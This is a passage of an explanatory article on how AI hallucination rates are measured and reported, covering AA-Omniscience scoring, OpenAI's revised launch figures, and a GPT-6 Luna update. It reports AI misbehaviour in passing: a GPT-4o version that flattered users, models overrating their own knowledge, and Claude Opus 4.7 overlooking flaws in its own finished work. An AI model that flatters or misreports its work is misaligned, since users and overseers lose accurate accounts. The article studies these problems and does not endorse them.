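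MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the September leaderboard, at 1%. It is a very small model and presumably abstained on most questions.

### How learning more can raise the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate can also make a model look much worse when it has become more useful. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its rate is 20 out of the 50 it did not get right, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to abstain on, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 10. Its rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, even though it makes the same errors as before.

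This matters because Artificial Analysis includes the rate in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, $1-H$, a weight of 5%, so together they contribute

$$10A + 5(1-H)$$

points out of 100. Penalising errors in a prominent ranking is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. But replacing an abstention with a right answer raises $H$ as well as $A$, and the contribution falls if

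$$H > 2(1-A).$$

On the rounded figures for version 1.1, Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of 69%, which is higher than the 64% given by $2(1-A)$. It would therefore lose a little credit if it correctly answered a question it had skipped. A score of right answers minus wrong answers doesn't have this problem.

Another test on the company's site, the company's version of a benchmark of legal work, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement.

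### The developers' own figures

OpenAI's own reported hallucination rates are very different from those from AA-Omniscience. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement from launch day. Early copies listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from about two hours later listed 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available models' performance.

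Astra hallucinated less than Sol in all three pairs of figures, but by different amounts. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the early copies, about a fifth in the later one, and just over half on AA-Omniscience. The questions or the denominators presumably differ, so a buyer who compares one company's figure with another's may learn nothing about the models.

Changing an assistant's style can affect its accuracy. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed these error rates only in a chart.

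The tables include results for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions. The average reply became 12% shorter, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, even though the scoring adjusts for length. The score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

This is the opposite of what the *FLAME* results would suggest, since a preference for detail added false claims in that experiment. Trimming a reply may remove caveats and well-supported facts as easily as padding, or the update may have changed something unrelated to length. OpenAI had earlier trouble with the same trade-off in April 2025, when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and explained that it had given too much weight to immediate ratings such as the thumbs-up button. Removing flattery is worthwhile, but the Luna update suggests that it doesn't necessarily make a model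 more accurate.

OpenAI published the shares of questions that GPT-5-mini and o4-mini answered correctly, answered incorrectly and left unanswered. The same three figures for Luna would show whether the new version can answer fewer questions correctly or guesses more often.

### Search, fallback models and newer releases

AA-Omniscience measures what a model does when it has to rely on memory. An assistant with web search can look up many of the same facts, and its errors may then come from misreading a page rather than from guessing. Google's FACTS Leaderboard has separate tests for recall and for staying faithful to a supplied document. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools help, but warns readers to consider who is measuring.

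A leaderboard score doesn't always come from a single model either. Anthropic passes some requests that its safety systems flag to an older model. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis found that this happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions it gave to Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 answering instead. If the two models differ in how readily they guess, the published rate combines both. Artificial Analysis also upgraded its grading models in August 2026 and reported slightly higher scores on the affected tests, so small differences between spring and autumn scores may not mean much.

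Contamination is another worry, since a model might have trained on the published questions. At launch, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private parts of version 1.1 and found that they differed by only 0.2 points on average. Because the public questions had only just appeared, this shows that the two parts are about equally hard, which will make later contamination easier to spot.

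New models also come out faster than evidence about them. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, all released between 9 and 18 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index with a score of 65. Because 85% of that index comes from other tests, the lead is weak evidence of which model is better at admitting ignorance.

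Models can also overstate what they know on tasks other than recalling facts. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. In biology exercises, the model was good at reviewing literature but poorly calibrated about how novel an idea was. It overrated minor variations on existing work, an error that a test made up of questions with known answers can't detect.

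### One disclosed training change

Companies rarely explain why one model abstains more than another, but Anthropic gave a partial explanation for Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the company left out a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, after finding that this part had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour.

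In Anthropic's tests, the new model was about a quarter as likely as Opus 4.7 to overlook flaws in its own work. When asked to summarise a coding session that contained flaws, it pointed them out 96.3% of the time. However, it scored 27 on AA-Omniscience, compared with 26 for Opus 4.7.

The article distinguishes admitting ignorance of a fact from admitting a mistake in finished work, and the figures support the distinction. Whatever made Opus 4.8 more honest about its work seems to have improved its overall score on facts very little, so a developer that reduces false claims of finished work may not reduce guessing. The two models probably differ in other ways that Anthropic has not disclosed, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Training two copies of one model, with and without the business component, and giving each both kinds of test would show how much that component mattered.
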